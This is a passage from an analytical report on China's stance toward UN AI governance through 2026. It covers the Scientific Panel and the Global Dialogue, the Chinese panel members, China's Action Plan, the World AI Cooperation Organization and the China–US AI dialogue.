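China lost on at least two of these points. In the October debate, Syria complained that the Compact contained nothing about unilateral coercive measures, and Britain welcomed the Compact's recognition of the human rights advisory service. Lynch reported no Chinese objection to the panel or the dialogue.

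China expressed its disappointment through a group statement that was much less warm than Lin's welcome two weeks earlier. Pakistan, speaking in the same debate for 16 countries including China, objected that the negotiators had worked from successive drafts instead of agreeing the text line by line. The group regretted that the Pact did not mention sovereign equality or non-interference, and that it left out earlier UN language on an open and non-discriminatory environment for science and technology, a phrase that China often uses against export controls.

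### The July 2025 Action Plan

On 26 July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai published a 13-point plan, which the Foreign Ministry posted as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). China then circulated it at the UN. The plan is the fullest Chinese response to the ideas in the final report, although it does not cite the report. It matches the report most clearly in supporting "the establishment and early operation" of the panel and the dialogue. China's 2024 position paper and Lin's reported remarks had mentioned only the dialogue.

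The plan follows other recommendations more loosely. It supports more dialogue on standards among existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, but does not propose a new exchange with a shared register. It proposes exploring a global data-sharing platform, along with privacy protection and lawful cross-border data flows. It also calls for risk testing, emergency response and ways to trace AI services. Much as the advisory body did, it gives companies, researchers and civil society a part in governance, while insisting on respect for national sovereignty.

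China's Global AI Governance Action Plan leaves out the global fund and the UN AI office. It also drops the UN agency that China had backed ten months earlier. On the day the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang instead proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai.

The plan does not use the phrase "human rights" either. It mentions privacy, discrimination, and the digital rights of women and children, and it calls on countries to carry out the Compact, which is based on human rights. But it does not make human rights the basis of governance, as the advisory body had. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu (2025) cited the Compact, China's July 2024 resolution and a recent statement by the BRICS countries as the basis for global AI governance. He did not include the advisory body either.

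### Principled or selective support

Jiang and Jiang see China as a consistent supporter of the UN that backs its words with resolutions, training and open-source technology. They take "main channel" to mean that the UN should connect scattered efforts and help align their rules, but need not have exclusive authority or strong regulatory power. On that definition, a supporter of the UN would want a panel, a dialogue and capacity-building, and China had no reason to endorse all seven recommendations. Their account fits the record well on the UN's role, which Beijing consistently defended, but they say little about why China's own plans leave out human rights.

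Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) are more suspicious. For *Framing AI at the UN*, they coded 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, and counted which themes appeared together with AI. Development accounted for 40% of these overlaps, governance for 29% and security for 13%. They conclude that China deliberately keeps its principles vague to limit outside scrutiny, and that it avoids data governance, surveillance and enforcement.

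The counts show that Chinese diplomats talk about AI mainly as a development issue, but they cannot show intent. The study also had no separate category for surveillance or human rights and did not compare China with other countries. The claim about data is also overstated, since both Chinese action plans deal with data sharing, security and privacy. But neither plan discusses state surveillance or proposes international enforcement.

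China's silence on enforcement is consistent with the final report, which did not recommend inspections or penalties either. Even sharing information about serious AI incidents would have been voluntary in the dialogue it proposed. China was also not alone in picking among the recommendations, since the United States rejected the AI office. The evidence that China's support was selective is strongest on human rights, where the leaked amendments show that it tried to narrow the Compact before praising the result.

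## China in the UN panel and dialogue that followed, August 2025 to December 2026

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly acted on two of the advisory body's seven recommendations by creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It did so through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Member states adopted the resolution without a vote, so no government had to go on record for or against it.

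China had called for both bodies in its Action Plan a month earlier, and has supported them at every recorded step since. It has also pressed them to focus on capacity-building, while setting up its own AI organisation outside the UN.

### What resolution 79/325 created

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. They publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects, and may not tell governments what to do. This is close to what the advisory body wanted, but narrower in one respect. The final report proposed that the panel commission research into warning signs of uncontrollable AI, whereas the resolution limits the panel to summarising and analysing existing research.

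Governments changed the dialogue more. It meets once a year instead of twice, for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its seven listed topics include capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open-source models, but not the sharing of information about serious AI incidents, which the advisory body had wanted. Two co-chairs write a non-binding summary of each meeting.

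The second meeting could matter more than the first. Its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, member states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The preamble of a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. By the United Nations draft of 17 July, negotiators had applied the limit to the resolution itself and to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The drafts don't show who asked for the change.

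The General Assembly had already opened a separate track for weapons and warfare in December 2024, with *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. But some dangers are both civilian and military. The Panel has concluded, for instance, that it may not examine malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where they concern the military. Jiang and Jiang count this restriction among the UN's weaknesses. They accept that civilian subjects are an easier place to start, but warn that a consensus confined to them may be too shallow to govern AI effectively. The restriction also excludes from both bodies the working group on AI for peace and security that Zeng had proposed.

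### Beijing's welcome and Washington's objection

Deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke for China on 25 September 2025, at the meeting in New York that launched the Dialogue. Ma called the resolution "a significant step forward in global AI governance" and praised Guterres and the diplomats who had coordinated the negotiations.

Ma then listed five principles from the Global Governance Initiative, a broader proposal that Xi had just made: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action. He warned against overstretching the concept of national security and against letting AI become "an instrument of hegemony". He named no country, but China makes the same complaint about American export controls. He did not mention human rights, although they are one of the Dialogue's seven topics.

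The United States took a very different position at the same UN session. Jiang and Jiang report that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under centralised control and global governance. Washington extended this objection to both the Panel and the Dialogue, although neither controls anything and the objection fits an international AI agency with enforcement powers much better.

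On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* lists China among the supporters, alongside American allies in Europe and Asia, so a yes vote was little evidence of siding with Beijing.

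China's representative used the occasion to ask the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The resolution partly supports this request, because the Panel's work is expected to inform capacity-building. But the Panel's task is to assess evidence on AI as a whole, and China was asking independent scientists to give special weight to capacity-building, its own main project at the UN.

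### Wang Jian and Song Haitao

Two of the panel's 40 members are Chinese: Wang Jian, an engineer who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business, and Song Haitao, who runs an AI institute in Shanghai.

The UN issued an open call for panel members in October 2025 and received more than 2,600 candidacies. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres proposed 40 names on 4 February, and the General Assembly appointed them eight days later. Governments therefore had more say than in 2023, when Guterres chose the advisory body himself. The resolution also required him to give "due consideration" to member states' nominees. No available source shows whether Beijing nominated Wang or Song.

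The resolution allows at most two members of any one nationality. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows that only China, Germany and the United States reached that limit. China now equals the United States in number of members, after having two to the United States' three on the advisory body.

Wang, born in 1962, is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and now directs ZJ Lab, a research laboratory. He was among the first to propose selling computing power as a public utility, according to KenaliTv's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. Song, who is 24 years younger, founded the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2019 with support from the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List*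 (2026) credits the institute with helping to start more than 20 companies and Song's team with helping to draft more than 100 technical standards.

Zeng and Zhang were known mainly for their work on AI ethics and law, whereas Wang and Song have mostly built AI systems and brought them into industry. Song's closest link to safety is his work on standards, including proposed safety requirements for humanoid robots. A scientific panel needs more engineers than a body that designs institutions, so the change is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted. But the Panel also includes a journalist, Maria Ressa, and a scholar of children's digital lives, Sonia Livingstone, so a Chinese lawyer or ethicist would also have been a plausible member.

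Song has a more direct role in Chinese diplomacy than Zeng or Zhang had through their known posts. He leads the Chinese side of a BRICS working group on high-performance computing and AI, and his university praises him for "advocating for Chinese perspectives" in international discussions. The formal rules on independence are also stricter this time. Every Panel member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government, though this does not require Song to give up his other posts.

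Commercial interests are harder to judge. Candidates had to disclose theirs to the UN, but the Panel's first report contains no individual declarations, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. Virginia Dignum served on the advisory body with Zeng and Zhang. She and her co-authors want the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, but they stress that they have no evidence of capture.

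### The July 2026 preliminary report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists Wang and Song as members but does not credit anyone with a particular section. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Wang and Song's contributions are as hard to trace as those of Zeng and Zhang to the advisory body's reports.

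Some of the content is favourable to China. The Panel names Qwen and DeepSeek and writes that Chinese developers gave a "powerful impetus" to open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It lists Shanghai's World AI Conference among the places where governments, scientists and developers already talk. It also cites an AI governance index that Zeng and his colleagues compiled, in a discussion of how poorly governments measure the effects of AI rules.

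Little of this needs to be explained by Chinese participation. Any survey of open models would include Qwen and DeepSeek, and the same passage names models from Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and elsewhere. But Qwen belongs to Alibaba, whose cloud business Wang founded. Nothing suggests that Wang wrote or altered the passage, and a published declaration of interests would let readers judge the connection.

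Other passages are less comfortable for Beijing. The Panel warns that concentrated AI power could enable "authoritarian capture", and it devotes a section to human rights, information and democracy. It also places China among the leaders in AI, although China speaks at the UN as a developing country. It cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and that companies in the two countries make almost all the leading general-purpose models.

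China is also not among the Panel's donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The resolution offered no new UN money and relied on voluntary contributions. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, comments on the donors and argues that support from rich countries should bring shared ownership and not only their agendas. It does not address why China, which wants the Panel to serve developing countries, was not helping to fund it.

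The Fudan article traces the Panel and the Dialogue back to the advisory body's final report, which Chinese officials have avoided doing. In February, Zhang said the new Panel would give policymakers an objective assessment of AI and help activate a coordinated response to a global AI crisis (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*). The resolution gives the Panel no role in emergencies, so her comment about a crisis response overstates its mandate.

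### Jia Guide at the first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke on the opening day about "bridging AI divides". *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (Yan Bin, 2026) reports that Jia asked all parties to uphold the UN as the main channel and to focus on capacity-building, and that he called China a pioneer in capacity-building. He also invited delegates to the World AI Conference in Shanghai later that month.

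Jia defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries "to independently choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides". The term more often refers to a state's control over the data, networks and technology within its borders, and China has long used sovereignty to defend its control of the internet. Jia's emphasis on the freedom to buy responds to an American strategy that Jiang and Jiang describe as seeking dominance by getting the rest of the world to adopt American technology.

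The definition would suit any country that sells AI abroad and fears that a rival will shut it out of markets. It is less useful to a country that cannot build, inspect or adapt the systems it buys, which is how the Panel describes most UN members. Such a country could choose freely between a Chinese and an American model and still depend entirely on the supplier. Jia's emphasis on capacity-building may be meant to reduce that dependence, but the available account of his speech is only two paragraphs long and does not connect the two ideas.

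### The seven recommendations in December 2026

Of the report's recommendations, only the Panel and the Dialogue have their own founding resolution. The latest available evidence on several of the others dates from mid-2026.

| Recommendation | State in December 2026 | China's recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | At work since March 2026; preliminary report in July | In favour; wants capacity-building as a "core issue" |
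| Policy dialogue | Yearly instead of twice a year; first session July 2026, next due May 2027 | In favour |
| Standards exchange | Not in resolution 79/325; three international standards bodies held a joint AI summit in December 2025 | None found on the exchange; favours dialogue among standards bodies |
| Capacity development network | A UN-supported network with a similar name and purpose exists | None found on the network; a Chinese university centre is a founding member |
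| Global fund | Still a proposal in July 2026, with its funding unsettled | None found |
| Data framework | Not in resolution 79/325, though open data is a Dialogue topic | None found on the framework; would explore a global data-sharing platform |
| UN AI office | No office for AI alone; the UN's digital office coordinates the work | None found |

China's silence on the fund and the AI office matches the July 2025 Action Plan, which mentioned neither. China may not stay silent on the fund. Guterres promised on 1 July to set out proposals "soon" for helping countries build capacity, according to a United Nations transcript, and any request for money would make it harder for China to avoid taking a position.

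The capacity network is the least certain entry. On 17 July 2026, a forum at the World AI Conference gathered members of a "Global AI Capacity Development Network". *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), published by Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, describes the network as supported by the UN. The centre is a founding member and says it helped design how the network cooperates. Other participants came from Cambodia, Senegal and an African research council. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy who had sat on the advisory body, told the forum that the network would become an "accelerator" for capacity-building.

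The network very probably puts the advisory body's idea into practice. The name is almost the same, the members are separate centres linked under UN auspices, and the UN official responsible for following up the final report took part. But the Fudan account does not cite the final report or show the network providing computing power or training data, both of which the advisory body had wanted. One Cambodian participant described infrastructure shortages as a bottleneck for the network. For now it looks more like a partnership of training and research institutions than the full service the final report proposed.

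### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest institutional project in this period is outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and China launched it at the Shanghai conference a year later. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding convention, according to China Daily (2026), and any other country may join.

Chinese officials present WAICO as a complement to the UN. Ma had hoped for "mutual reinforcement" between it and the Global Dialogue. On 31 July 2026, Fu Cong, the ambassador in New York, told diplomats from more than 70 countries and organisations that WAICO would work on capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and uses of AI. He repeated that the UN was the main channel. At the same briefing, Gill welcomed the Shanghai conference but added that the UN "should remain the inclusive home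 for AI governance".

There is a good case that WAICO complements the UN where it can supply what the UN lacks. The Panel depends on donors, the Dialogue lasts two days a year, and the global fund has no settled source of money. Moses Jeres, a Zambian diplomat, told the briefing that computing power was the main constraint for most African countries and that the promises made in Shanghai on access to it were therefore "of real consequence". If China keeps those promises, developing countries will gain access to computing power that no UN body now offers them.

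The UN already has a forum for policy dialogue that is open to every member state, so a second one in WAICO would compete with it for ministers' attention and for the right to frame the questions. Jiang and Jiang themselves argue that governance efforts outside the UN make it harder for the UN to lead, though they chiefly mean exclusive Western groups. WAICO is open to everyone and so less divisive than the G7, but its 29 signatories are a small fraction of the UN's 193 members, and the topics Fu listed for it do not include human rights, which the Dialogue must discuss.

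WAICO also fits poorly with a position China has endorsed elsewhere. Yao et al. (2026) note in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* that the BRICS countries, including China, adopted a declaration in 2025 that rejects fragmentation and duplication in AI governance. The Fudan team sees no conflict and describes WAICO as a platform for the Global South within an order centred on the UN. That could be right, but in September 2024 Beijing wanted an AI agency inside the UN, and it later built WAICO outside the UN. A UN agency would have needed the agreement of many more governments, including some that distrust China.

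### The China–US AI dialogue

The Chinese and US governments set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026. At a press conference on 28 September, a reporter suggested that this was closer to the American model of governance than to China's, and asked whether Beijing had changed its position and whether such a mechanism could be enough.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China "consistently maintains" that the UN should be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Guo said China was also willing to talk to the United States, and called that dialogue a way to advance AI for good worldwide and part of a stable relationship between the two countries. He did not say whether the dialogue would be enough, or which questions belonged in which forum.

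There are good reasons to have both. The United States voted against the Panel's members and objects to the Dialogue, so the UN is a poor place to negotiate with it. Military AI is outside the mandate of both UN bodies, and the two countries have obvious reasons to discuss it because they are nuclear powers with the most advanced AI industries. But the published answer gives no agenda, so it is unclear whether they will.

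The reporter's doubt is still reasonable. In 2025 Ma told the UN that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". If Beijing and Washington settle the rules for the most powerful systems between themselves, the other 191 UN members will have a forum for capacity-building but very little say over the technology the Panel worries about most.
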